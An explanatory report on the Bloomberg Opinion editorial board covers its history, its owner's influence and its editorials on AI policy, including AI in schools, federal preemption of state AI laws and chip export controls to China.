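# The Bloomberg Opinion editorial board on AI policy

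## What counts as a Bloomberg editorial and who writes it

The Bloomberg Opinion editorial board is a group of editors and writers who publish their shared views in unsigned editorials. Bloomberg Opinion, which began in 2011 as Bloomberg View, is the commentary arm of Bloomberg News. Michael Bloomberg and the journalist Matthew Winkler started Bloomberg News in 1990 to serve subscribers to Bloomberg's financial terminals. Many of Bloomberg Opinion's readers work in finance. When it launched, the company counted more than 300,000 business and finance professionals on its terminal service (Bloomberg, 2011). On artificial intelligence, the board has written about schools and universities, taxation, the danger of a financial bust and, in December 2025, state AI laws.

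### Telling an editorial from a column

Columnists write most of what Bloomberg Opinion publishes, and they speak for themselves. An editorial gives the publication's view and carries the byline "The Editors" or "The Editorial Board" instead of an author's name. A line at the end explains whose opinion it is. In *Kids spend hours in school on screens. And for what?*, a February 2026 editorial, that line describes the board as publishing "the views of the editors across a range of national and global affairs".

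Signed columns end with a disclaimer. Clive Crook's 2026 column *Humans can decide whether AI kills or creates jobs* ends with the disclaimer that it "does not necessarily reflect the opinion of the editorial board or Bloomberg LP", although the biographical note directly below identifies Crook as a board member. A signed column by a board member is therefore not an editorial.

Michael Bloomberg's own articles fit neither pattern. Two that he signed in 2025, on laptops and on AI in schools, end with a note identifying him as founder and majority owner of Bloomberg LP, but omit the usual disclaimer. This is presumably because the disclaimer separates the author from the company "and its owners", which would make no sense in an article by the majority owner. But the disclaimer also covers the editorial board, so without it the articles don't indicate whether the board agrees with him.

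Reprints also make it harder to tell who wrote a piece. Since 2011 Bloomberg has offered its opinion articles to other outlets to republish under licence, and much of the freely readable record consists of these copies. Some keep the original labels. The website ArcaMax, for example, heads an editorial "Editorial" and Michael Bloomberg's articles "Commentary". But the Pennsylvania news site TribLIVE signed its copy of Bloomberg's *Does college still have a purpose in the age of ChatGPT?* only "Bloomberg", which could mean the company, the opinion section or Michael Bloomberg himself. The piece was an editorial from May 2025, and the technology news site Slashdot attributed it to the board in its summary.

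Headlines can also change when articles are reprinted. Michael Bloomberg's *AI Won’t Give Kids the Education They Need* (2025), as subscribers saw it, ran on ArcaMax as *AI won't give American children the education they need*. The company's own subscription pages are a better source for exact dates and labels. The page for Bloomberg's *Kids Spend Hours in School on Screens. And for What?* (2026) has the word "Editorial" in the headline and a publication time of 11:00 UTC on 11 February, but a login prompt cuts the text off in the second paragraph. The reprint has the full text but gives only the year. Because newspapers choose what to reprint, the editorials that are free to read probably lean towards subjects with a wide general readership, such as schools. Editorials that no newspaper reprinted may still exist behind the paywall.

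### The launch and the first editorial

In December 2010 Bloomberg hired David Shipley, who had edited the op-ed page of the New York Times, and James Rubin, a former assistant secretary of state, to build the new section. In the hiring announcement, which World of Print carried, Rubin promised "ideology-free, empirically-based editorial positions". Shipley told The Huffington Post in April 2011 that he planned two unsigned editorials a day, one on domestic and one on foreign policy, and that the board would go "issue by issue". When pressed for a label, he said "fiscally conservative and socially liberal" might do, but only in very broad terms.

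The board devoted its first editorial, in May 2011, to defending unsigned editorials. In the passages quoted in Poynter's *Why Bloomberg View is publishing old-fashioned editorials* (2011), the board granted that unsigned opinion looks old-fashioned when everybody markets a personal brand. It defended the form on grounds of consistency, arguing that editorials can fit together logically, each one "a piece of the larger puzzle", and can hold up as circumstances change.

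That is a more demanding standard than a columnist faces, who has to answer only for his or her own earlier columns. A board that justifies anonymity by consistency has to reconcile each new editorial with its earlier ones, including those that former members wrote, or explain why its position has changed.

The same editorial pledged the section to transparency, tolerance, nonpartisanship and intellectual honesty, and "to free markets and data-driven solutions". The American Conservative dismissed these as vague promises in place of a philosophy. The complaint is fair enough about tolerance and honesty, since hardly any publication declares itself against them. It is less fair about free markets, a substantive commitment that is in some tension with Rubin's "ideology-free". That commitment gives readers some idea of how the board is likely to approach a new tax or licensing rule.

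### Who has led the board, and who sits on it

The company named thirteen people to the first board, including Shipley and Rubin. Most were journalists. Michael Kinsley had been the founding editor of Slate and had run the editorial page of the Los Angeles Times. Mary Duenwald and Tobin Harshaw followed Shipley from the New York Times, and Timothy Lavin came from The Atlantic. Stuart Seldowitz was a career diplomat. The company did not mention a technical background for any of the members.

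The company fired Rubin after ten months, according to an account that Talking Biz News excerpted, and he said afterwards that he had wanted something closer to a centrist think tank than "yet another opinion website". *Bloomberg to combine Gadfly, View into one site* (Roush, 2018) reported the company's announcement in January 2018 that it would merge Bloomberg View with Gadfly, its site for quick business commentary, under the present name, Bloomberg Opinion. Shipley left in 2022, after more than eleven years. In a farewell note that Talking Biz News published, John Micklethwait, the editor-in-chief of Bloomberg News, credited him with making the section a champion of "the radical center in American politics" and named Tim O'Brien as his successor. Bloomberg Media's *Timothy L. O’Brien* lists O'Brien as senior executive editor of Bloomberg Opinion.

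Running the section and chairing the board may be different jobs. An undated conference biography from FISD, a trade association for the financial data industry, lists Clive Crook under the heading "Head of Editorial Board, Bloomberg", but its text calls him only a member, as does the note under his 2026 column. Crook, a former deputy editor of The Economist, covers economics for the board and is the easiest current member to identify. The editorials don't list the board's members, so its current membership is much harder to establish than its membership in 2011.

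There is also little on record about how the board reaches a position. According to the 2011 announcement, board members would both write and edit the editorials, and Shipley spoke of following the analysis on each issue with the help of Bloomberg's data. Neither he nor the company explained whether members vote, who decides when they disagree, or whether a dissenter can stand aside.

### The owner's influence and the gap of 2019–20

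Michael Bloomberg was mayor of New York when Bloomberg View opened, and conflict-of-interest rules required him to keep his distance from the daily running of his company. Bloomberg View set up in the building that housed his philanthropy. *Bloomberg View's new digs* (Roush, 2011) relays an unnamed insider's claim to Forbes that this arrangement was a way around the rules, because it let the mayor meet the editors and influence what they wrote. Shipley described a more limited role, in which the mayor would have no "day-to-day involvement" but could involve himself from time to time. Before the board had published anything, Shipley believed the mayor would be comfortable taking one position at City Hall while Bloomberg View published another on the same day.

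Bloomberg read the editorials. In the account of Rubin's dismissal, a former columnist tells of finding Bloomberg on the phone with Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, reading him an editorial about an executive who had publicly resigned from the bank.

The most direct statement about Michael Bloomberg's influence came on 24 November 2019, eight years after the launch, when he entered the race for the Democratic presidential nomination. In *Bloomberg News Responds to Bloomberg's Entry into the Race*, Micklethwait (2019) told the staff that Opinion was the part of the newsroom with which the owner had the most contact and that "our editorials have reflected his views." Micklethwait suspended the board and all unsigned editorials. Shipley, O'Brien and some board members took leave to join the campaign; Columbia Journalism Review reported that five colleagues went with the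 two editors. Columnists continued as before.

Micklethwait was the person best placed to know, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But his sentence doesn't establish whether the owner dictates positions or hires editors who already think much as he does and so rarely needs to. The company's 2019 decision to stop the editorials but keep the columns fits either account. It makes sense if the company thought readers, or election regulators, might take an editorial for the candidate's own speech. The New York Sun's *The Bloomberg Blackout* started from the same assumption but argued for continuing the editorials. The piece, which was favorable to them, described them as the means by which the business "expresses its owner's views", and asked what better way a candidate could have of setting out his positions day by day.

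Fortune (2019) reported the halt to editorials the next morning, so it certainly took place. When it ended is less clear. Bloomberg Opinion told readers that the suspension would last "so long as Mike is a candidate", and he withdrew on 4 March 2020, 101 days after the announcement. That day Micklethwait sent staff another note, published in *Bloomberg News returns to normal election coverage* (Roush, 2020). He restored the normal rules for election coverage but did not mention editorials, so the first one after the halt may have appeared that week or later.

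### AI in schools: the owner's view and the board's

Michael Bloomberg's column of 29 October 2025 is a good test of how far the two can be told apart. It responded to a White House meeting that September where technology executives and officials had promoted chatbot tutors and automated lesson plans. Bloomberg argued mainly from history. More than a decade earlier, he wrote, Google and other companies had promised that cheap laptops would personalise learning, but schools spent billions and test scores fell to historic lows. He said AI would bring still more screen time, and cited a preliminary study in which adults who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed weaker critical thinking over time than those who used a search engine or no technology. He also objected to an executive order of April 2025 that called for very young children to master AI, because he thought public education should not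 be about learning to use any one tool.

He wrote that states should require officials to evaluate independent research before approving AI products. Until the data are available, he said, schools should monitor AI use, limit it and gear it "toward older students", but he did not ask for a ban. He called himself "a big believer in AI" and disclosed that his company had invested in it for more than fifteen years.

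Bloomberg's tone is more confident than his evidence supports. The essay study tested adults, and he admitted that the long-term effect on children is unclear. The comparison with laptops supports his argument only if laptops caused the fall in scores, and the timing alone cannot show that they did. To his credit, he also reported an OECD finding that weakens his case. An hour or less of computer-based learning was associated with higher mathematics scores, and the pattern reversed only as screen time rose.

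No editorial devoted to AI in primary and secondary schools has been found. The closest is a February 2026 editorial on classroom screens, which has a few lines on AI. The board mainly criticised "edtech", by which it meant software that teaches traditional subjects on a device. American schools spent $30 billion on educational technology in 2024, about ten times what they spent on textbooks. In the board's judgement, most independent studies find that learning online is often less effective than learning from paper. It argued that people retain what they learn because of the effort involved, and said that readers remember words partly by their place on a page and that writing by hand engages more of the brain than typing. Because it believed that "friction is the learning", the board objected to many schools' hope that AI will relieve students of "rote memorization".

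The board concluded that schools should by default prohibit technology from the classroom "unless it's proven to be effective". An AI mathematics tutor fits the board's definition of edtech, so this rule would seem to keep it out until good trials show that it works. That is stricter than the owner's advice to limit and monitor. The board was more lenient about technical education, such as learning to code, which it distinguished from edtech. It thought some screen time was defensible there, especially for older students. A class on how AI works could plausibly count as technical education.

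The board's evidence also has a gap, because the change in IQ scores it cites began before most pupils had a school device. It opened with the finding that scores in the West stopped rising about two decades ago, and offered screen-based teaching as "one potential factor". But Google released the Chromebook, the cheap laptop that Michael Bloomberg blames for much of the trouble, only in 2011. The OECD result supports a time limit more than a prohibition.

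The board took a position on AI in universities before the owner's AI column appeared. In its May 2025 editorial, it accepted that putting AI into college curricula "surely makes sense in many respects", because employers will expect graduates to use it. It worried about the humanities, where the purpose of an assignment is the work of weighing rival views and reaching a judgement. It recommended clear rules on when students may use AI, honour codes with real penalties, pencil-and-paper tests and oral exams. The board noted that AI-text detectors were still easy to evade and prone to false accusations, but it expected them to improve.

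It is difficult to say whether the board followed its owner or the owner followed the board. On classroom devices, the owner published first. In March 2025, Bloomberg's *Kids are spending too much class time on laptops* presented much of the case that the board made eleven months later, including the figure of roughly 90% for schools that hand out devices and the preference for books and pens. But the same ideas were circulating more widely at Bloomberg Opinion. In *AI should be taught in prisons, not primary schools*, Catherine Thorbecke also wrote in 2026 that people learn through friction and struggle. She went further than either the board or the owner by rejecting any use of AI in primary schools. Her column carries the standard disclaimer.

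## The case for one national rule book, and the EU AI Act

The United States has no general federal law on AI. State legislatures have filled part of the gap with laws on subjects such as faked sexual images and political advertising. Since 2025, politicians in Washington have argued over whether federal law should override these state laws. Lawyers call such an override preemption. The board argued for a single set of rules in *AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow*, which Bloomberg published on 4 December 2025.

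### What the board argued

The editorial opened with the industry's success. AI had attracted about $150 billion in private investment by the previous year, and Goldman Sachs Research estimated that generative AI, which produces text and images, could add $7 trillion to the world's output over a decade. More people and companies were using it, and new models kept beating expectations. The board asked whether it was wise "to put 50 different US statehouses in charge of regulating the AI revolution." It thought this was already happening, as state lawmakers had introduced some 600 AI bills in 2024 and still more in 2025.

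The rest of the editorial, including whatever the board wanted Congress to enact, is behind a paywall. But the headline and opening are enough to reconstruct the outline of its argument: AI is doing well and promises large gains, but the states are on course to regulate it in up to fifty different ways, which would put those gains at risk, so one set of rules should apply everywhere. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that fifty sets of rules would do damage, which the opening implies but does not defend.

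Others on the same side have defended it. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), which the libertarian magazine published on the day of the editorial, warned of a "regulatory thicket" and cited about 100 AI measures that 38 states had passed that year. A company that offers one model across the country has to learn each state's law and keep the records it requires. Where the laws conflict, the company has to change the product from state to state or build to the strictest standard. Each new law adds to compliance costs, even if it is reasonable on its own.

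The board's opening figures support this less than they seem to. The $7 trillion is a forecast for the whole world, and American state laws would affect only part of it. The industry's success also counts against the board's worry, since AI companies were thriving after two years in which state lawmakers had introduced hundreds of bills. The board could fairly answer that bills take time to pass and laws take time to come into force, so any damage would come later. Its case would then be a forecast, and the evidence for it has to come from the laws states have enacted.

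### How much the states have regulated

Most state AI bills fail. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. That is fewer than one in five of the board's 600 bills, although the two counts may define an AI bill differently. Most of the laws were narrow. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. Sixteen set up bodies to study the technology, and fifteen created programmes to fund research into its use, neither of which costs an AI company much.

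Colorado's AI Act went much further, covering systems that help make "consequential" decisions about people, for example in housing, employment, health care and education. As the law stood in September 2025, developers would have to document their systems, assess them for racial, gender and political bias, and face liability if they did not take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It put these duties on developers before anyone had used their software, whereas courts usually hold an employer or landlord liable after discrimination has happened.

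Supporters of preemption have a strong example in Colorado. In testimony for the 2025 hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer pointed out that Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed the state's AI law, had since called on Congress to preempt it, and that state lawmakers had voted to delay it. Thierer works for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Polis's position is his strongest evidence, because Polis has no such leaning and politicians rarely ask Congress to cancel laws they signed.

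Polis's complaint combines the cost of meeting Colorado's requirements with the cost of meeting different requirements in other states. A national rule book would remove only the second. If Congress copied Colorado's law word for word, companies would have a single set of rules but would still have to do all the bias assessments. Much of the case against Colorado's law is therefore a case for lighter rules, which is separate from the argument in the board's headline.

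Other states had also not followed Colorado by the time of Fu and Phillips-Robins's study. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas cut its version down before passing it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have regulated developers to reduce extreme risks from AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not materialised. Bullock (2025), a lawyer, agreed in the essay *AI Federalism*, published ten days before the editorial, that the state laws then in force placed no significant burden on developers.

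Bullock conceded one good reason to act before any damage appears. Early rules for a new technology can be hard to undo because companies and officials build around them, and a bad rule may outlast the conditions that produced it. This "lock-in" is probably the best support for the board's worry, since it doesn't depend on showing that state laws have already done harm. But it applies equally to a hasty federal law, which would lock in the whole country at once.

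### The case for leaving it to the states

The most forceful reply to the board's position starts from Congress's failure to act. In the 2026 article *AI needs rules -- and states cannot be forced to wait*, J.B. Branch, who works on AI policy for the consumer group Public Citizen, called state regulation "the only meaningful safeguard" between Americans and a growing set of harms. He listed fraud against older people, faked intimate images of girls, software that rejects job applicants without explanation, and chatbots that he linked to suicides. He argued that if Congress blocks the states and passes nothing itself, companies will be free to test powerful systems on the public.

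"Only" is too strong, because laws against fraud and discrimination apply whether or not the offender used AI, and one purpose of the Texas law was to confirm this for discrimination. But Branch is right that general laws leave gaps. Twenty-two states passed laws on AI-generated sexual images in a single year, presumably because their lawmakers thought existing law was inadequate.

Branch also denied that companies need fifty versions of a product. He said they build to the strictest major state standard, often California's, and use it nationwide, as many did after California passed its Consumer Privacy Act. This is a good answer on cost, at least for the giant companies he had in mind, which have compliance departments that start-ups lack. But if everyone builds to California's standard, California's legislature is regulating AI for people in Texas and Florida who have no vote there. Supporters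 of preemption care about this just as much as cost, and several Republicans who supported a ban on state AI laws complained about it.

His remaining argument was that state regulation can't be crushing innovation, because investment is booming and technology companies' revenues keep rising. The board used the same boom to argue that there was something precious to protect. Neither inference is safe, because the boom shows that state laws have not been ruinous so far, but not how much faster or slower the industry would have grown without them.

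Later in December 2025, *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, dismissed the complaint about a patchwork as hollow. It argued that nearly every other consumer industry copes with local rules, and named cars, toys, food and drugs. These are odd examples, because federal law is unusually strong in several of them. Congress overrode state limits on car emissions in 1967, with an exception for California, stopped states from adding their own requirements for medical devices, and set national rules for food labels. The carmakers' history does suggest that an industry can live with some variety. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the companies learned to manage two standards, one for California and one for everybody else, but not more.

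### When one national rule makes sense

Fu and Phillips-Robins start from the economic principle that the most local government that can manage a problem, and that bears the consequences of its decisions, should handle it. States do well where conditions vary by place and where experiments are useful, while national rules do better where companies gain a lot from operating at scale or where regulators need scarce expertise that would be wasteful to duplicate fifty times.

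By that test, different parts of AI belong at different levels. Building a large general-purpose model is a national business, because the costs of research and data centres come up front, serving each extra customer is relatively cheap, and the same model supports many products. The risks are also national when they concern weapons or large cyberattacks, and federal agencies have more of the relevant knowledge. The use of AI by schools and local police fits better at the state level, since states have always supervised both. The board's phrase about statehouses taking charge of "the AI revolution" doesn't distinguish between these cases. Its case for national rules is much stronger for the makers of the largest models than for the many people who use them.

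Food labelling shows how uniform rules can win support from people who at first distrust them. In the late 1980s many states were considering labelling bills, and food manufacturers asked Congress to override them. State leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress then gave companies a single rule book, stricter than the industry would have written, and let the states enforce the rules but not change them. The administration of George H.W. Bush, which had doubted the need for preemption, came to support it.

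Congress has sometimes acted against a single state. In 2014, Vermont passed a law that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a far weaker national standard. Only Vermont had such a law in effect, but Connecticut and Maine had passed versions that would start once enough other states joined, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Experts also broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress has good reason to override an outlier state when its rule is flawed and likely to become the national standard. They thought Colorado's AI law was arguably flawed but not likely to spread.

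Their answer depends on how rules spread, and they looked mainly at whether other states were copying Colorado. If Branch is right that companies adopt the strictest big state's standard everywhere, a California law could govern the whole country even if no other state passed it. California's governor postponed a test of this idea when he vetoed SB 1047.

### What would replace the state laws

A single rule book could be demanding or nearly empty, and Congress has fought most sharply over which it would be. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. Bullock recounts that its supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, added exceptions for laws that treat AI like any other technology, and made it a condition of new federal broadband money. The Senate still removed it by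 99 votes to 1. In November 2025 Republicans tried to attach another preemption measure to the annual defence bill.

The moratorium would not have replaced the state laws with federal duties. That was unusual, though Bullock acknowledged that Congress has sometimes preempted states to deregulate. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while reducing federal control of the same things. But it left in place many state laws on matters such as damaged luggage, airport zoning and the licensing of pilots. The AI moratorium had no comparable limit. Bullock asked readers to imagine a similar ban in the early years of electricity that would have left Washington to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines.

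Bullock proposed instead that Congress override state laws only on subjects where it imposed a federal duty. If Congress required the largest developers to publish safety information and protected their whistleblowers, it would override state laws on those two subjects, such as the relevant parts of California's SB 53, but leave state rules on self-driving cars in place. Congress would then revisit the division between federal and state law as the technology changed. The plan's weakness is that it depends on Congress passing AI laws repeatedly, and Bullock himself thought Congress would most likely pass none.

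The board's headline suggests that it supports federal duties for companies, since a rule book implies rules to follow. But a headline is weak evidence, and the opening lines are compatible with anything from a strict licensing system to a few reporting requirements. No board editorial has been found on the 2025 moratorium, SB 1047 or the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI.

The board opened with a warning about statehouses, which a reader of its colleagues' columns alone would not have expected. Two weeks before the editorial, Lee (2025) had attacked the plan to revive the moratorium in a signed Bloomberg column, *A White House Power Grab on AI Would Be a Huge Mistake*, saying it would leave AI's future to "a few tech power players". The day before the editorial, the technology columnist Parmy Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, had written about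 the retreat from regulation since 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, convened the first AI safety summit. Sunak now told her that the right thing was "not to regulate".

By 2026 the main proposals for a national rule book included duties for companies. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had led the fight against the moratorium because it could let technology companies go on exploiting children and creators. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which her Senate office published that April, she promoted her own bill for a national standard and argued that technology companies should owe the public a duty of care, as makers of coffee pots and operators of theme parks do. Her position was coherent, since she had objected to preemption without obligations and her own proposal included them. It suggests that the 99–1 vote was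 a poor guide to what senators think of national rules as such.

Representative Sam Liccardo proposed that companies earn preemption instead of receiving it automatically. Under his bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would define the best safety practices for each category of risk. A model that met them would be protected from liability under state law for that category, while a less careful competitor would remain exposed. The patchwork of state laws that the board deplores would therefore give companies a reason to meet the federal standard. The design relies heavily on that standard being strong, since a weak one would protect companies that had taken few precautions.

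The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in 2026, would set federal transparency, oversight and incident-reporting requirements for developers of the most advanced models. An August article in Fortune (2026) argued that the dispute over preemption was overshadowing such efforts. But Congress can't easily set that dispute aside, because relief from state laws is the main thing it can offer companies in return for accepting federal duties.

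### Europe's single rule book

The European Union already has one AI law rather than 27 national ones. The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for others according to how risky lawmakers judged them, and places further obligations on makers of general-purpose models. It meets the demand for uniformity but still drew heavy opposition from business. In July 2025 a group of European corporate leaders wanted the EU to pause it, amid fears of falling behind in building more capable systems. They evidently objected to the rules' contents and timing, since a pause would not reduce differences between countries. *Europe’s AI Law Needs a Smart Pause, Not a Stop* (Olson, 2025), a signed column, took a middle position, as its headline indicates.

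That autumn the European Commission announced that it would revise the Act, parts of which had not yet come into force. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reported that commentators believed the Trump administration had influenced the decision, after American pressure to loosen the rules on large US companies. Civil society groups that had campaigned for the law, among them European Digital Rights and Access Now, feared losing what they had won.

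There is no known board editorial on the EU AI Act, from its proposal to the plans to revise it. The December 2025 editorial doesn't show what the board thinks of the Act, because someone who wants one rule book for America could admire the European law for its uniformity or dislike it for its demands. The board's commitment to free markets doesn't settle which of these would matter more to it.

### Oversight of the most advanced models

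In 2026 the American debate moved towards stricter supervision. In May, Olson (2026) reported in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI had agreed to give US officials early access to new models for national security tests, and that the White House had dropped its light-touch approach and begun to explore standards. She wrote that government oversight was the one thing AI was missing, and thought Britain was better placed than the United States to provide it.

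By July the heads of three leading AI companies had each proposed a regulator, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could immediately block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, starting with voluntary reviews that might later become compulsory. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led international forum to certify countries and companies. All three proposals targeted the small class of models that could cause catastrophic harm. Any of them could supply the national rules that the board called for in its headline, but Amodei's would give Washington more power over companies than Hassabis's would at first.

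Later that month another signed Bloomberg column, Gautam Mukunda's *AI has no future without credible regulation* (2026), called for a non-partisan government agency guided by experts. Mukunda tied his argument to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June and warned the industry that it might get the weak regulation it had wished for.

It is unclear whether the board has moved in the same direction. No editorial has surfaced on testing models before release, the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, calls to slow AI development, the federal bills or the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but Bloomberg may well have published some that no newspaper reprinted. The closest is an April 2026 editorial, *Taxing artificial intelligence would be a big mistake*, in which the board rejected taxes meant to slow job losses, saying that "trying to hold back the tide is the wrong answer". The board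 could oppose those taxes and still want the government to delay a model that had failed a safety test.

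## Chip exports to China and antitrust cases against technology companies

In January 2025 the board backed the export controls that stop American companies from selling their most powerful AI chips to China, one of the tightest federal restrictions on the AI industry. On antitrust, the law against monopolies and mergers that harm competition, it has mostly sided with the technology companies. Only one editorial on chips has been found, and only three on antitrust, of which one is certainly the board's and two probably are.

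### The editorial on DeepSeek

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration announced export controls that barred American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the controls as a landmark in relations between the two countries. Nvidia responded by selling China weaker chips that complied with the limits.

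In January 2025, just before leaving office, the administration extended the limits to most of the world through a rule called the AI diffusion framework. The rule put countries into three groups and capped chip sales to most of them (Fortune, 2025). Close allies could buy fairly freely, while China remained shut out. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counted about 150 countries in the capped middle group and objected that the caps would reduce demand for American chips and encourage those countries to build computing systems without them.

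Later that month the Chinese start-up DeepSeek shocked stock markets with a cheap and powerful reasoning model. It had already reported training a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million, which cast doubt on the idea that advanced AI needs huge numbers of the best chips. The board responded on 30 January in *DeepSeek’s AI Triumph Shouldn’t Deep-Six Chip Curbs* (2025), which Bloomberg Law carried. It called the models a genuine accomplishment but "not an argument for lifting those sanctions". It then turned to the diffusion framework, which the new Trump administration was reviewing, but its verdict is behind the paywall. That verdict can't be inferred from the headline, since a supporter of controls on China could still object to rationing chips for India or Poland. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025.

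*DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), published a few days later by the research organisation RAND, reached the same conclusion as the board and argued that DeepSeek had benefited from gaps in the controls. The original rules still let Nvidia sell China the H800, a chip good enough for serious AI work. Smugglers brought in other chips, and officials updated the rules so slowly that Chinese companies had time to stockpile. If RAND is right, DeepSeek had plenty of good American chips, so its success doesn't show what a talented team could do without them.

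No board editorial has been found on the October 2022 controls themselves or on the two 2025 deals in which President Trump loosened them.

### The revenue deals of 2025

In August 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip and AMD its MI308 to China if they paid the US government 15% of the revenue. Neither chip was cutting-edge. In December he approved the H200, Nvidia's second-best chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), he said shipments would go only to "approved customers". The Commerce Department has since considered licences case by case, as CSIS's *Export Controls* explains.

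Critics objected to the chip sales, the government's cut, or both. In *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025), Chatham House was less concerned about the H20, which it thought unlikely to transform Chinese AI, than about the precedent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave some reason for that concern when he called the August deal a "beta test" and asked "why not expand it?" (Fortune, 2025). In *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported selling the H200 but opposed the cut. It wanted the administration to use its trade talks with China to win market access for American chipmakers instead.

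Giving the Treasury a cut of sales doesn't make a chip that endangers national security any safer, and if a chip poses no such danger, the government has no security reason to charge for the licence. The charge also gives officials a financial motive to approve sales that they are supposed to judge on security grounds.

The Wall Street Journal's editorial board objected to both parts of the December deal. In *Trump Says Chips Ahoy to Xi Jinping* (2025), it asked why a president would give away one of America's main technological advantages, and joked that the Indians had struck a better bargain when they sold Manhattan. It also warned that the sales would leave less computing capacity for American companies, including start-ups, and that China could eventually copy the technology. As for the money, in a passage that Raw Story quoted, the board noted that the Constitution gives Congress the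 power to tax, and accused Trump of "trading national security for pennies on the dollar".

In an editorial that month, The Washington Post (2025) attacked Trump's trade policy as inconsistent, contrasting his calm about helping China catch up in AI with his alarm about the trade deficit, which the United States has run every year since 1976. In July 2026, The New York Times's editorial board urged regulators to refuse H200 licences unless they were confident that the chips would not strengthen Chinese AI. It also wanted the government to keep its ban on Blackwell, Nvidia's best available line, extend the ban to the next generation, and give more staff to the bureau that tracks American chips.

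Bloomberg's board agreed with the other three that the export controls should stay. But its editorial came before either revenue deal, so their positions can't be compared beyond that.

### Whether the controls slow China down

Nvidia argues that the export controls defeat their own purpose because its absence from China only helps Chinese chipmakers catch up, according to Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025). Chinese AI companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei and other local suppliers, which then have more money to spend on improving their chips. ITIF added that Nvidia's chips work directly with the programming tools that most AI developers use, whereas Huawei's use a different platform. Switching is slow and expensive, so a developer who has moved to Huawei may never return to Nvidia.

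Nvidia has a large financial interest in this. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion for 2025. But people who don't sell chips have made similar arguments. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* concluded that "scarcity fosters innovation", in that a shortage of chips had pushed Chinese engineers to do more with fewer.

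This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the controls help Chinese AI overall. American companies can use efficient training methods too, and they have more chips. People at the top of Chinese AI also describe the shortage as a serious handicap. The New York Times quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." China's premier, Li Qiang, has acknowledged that a lack of chips and computing power was slowing AI development. Liang would gain if Washington lifted the bans, so Li's remark is better evidence. A premier has little to gain from admitting a national weakness. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* also cites Chinese executives who name computing power as their bottleneck, and attributes the policy's failures to weak enforcement.

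The effect on China's chip industry is harder to judge. *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, published in Foreign Policy In Focus in June 2026, argues that each restriction gives China another reason to build what America withholds. SMIC, China's state-backed chipmaker, has pushed foreign machines beyond their rated limits to make chips that the controls were meant to prevent. But the article accepts that the controls delayed China's access to the most advanced manufacturing by several years, which is a large part of what their supporters wanted.

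The New York Times answered Nvidia that China's leaders already want their own chip industry and lack only the technical ability. This is right about the leaders but leaves out the companies. A Chinese AI company that would rather have Nvidia chips may buy from Huawei if it has no alternative, and its orders help Huawei improve. The Times's comparison with the Cold War, when Washington did not share nuclear technology with Moscow, doesn't help much either, because the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb by 1949.

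Trump's approval of the H200 provided a rough test of Nvidia's argument. Seven months later, according to the Times, no sales had gone through, and China seemed to be waiting for Nvidia's most advanced chips. ITIF had reported strong demand from Chinese companies, but also efforts by their government to restrict the use of American chips. The United States can't easily keep China dependent on its chips if the Chinese government won't let companies buy them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) had predicted something like this the previous August, when it doubted that commercial lock-in would work on a "Leninist" state. But China's reluctance also counts against the claim that the shortage is crippling, since a government desperate for computing power would presumably have accepted the H200s.

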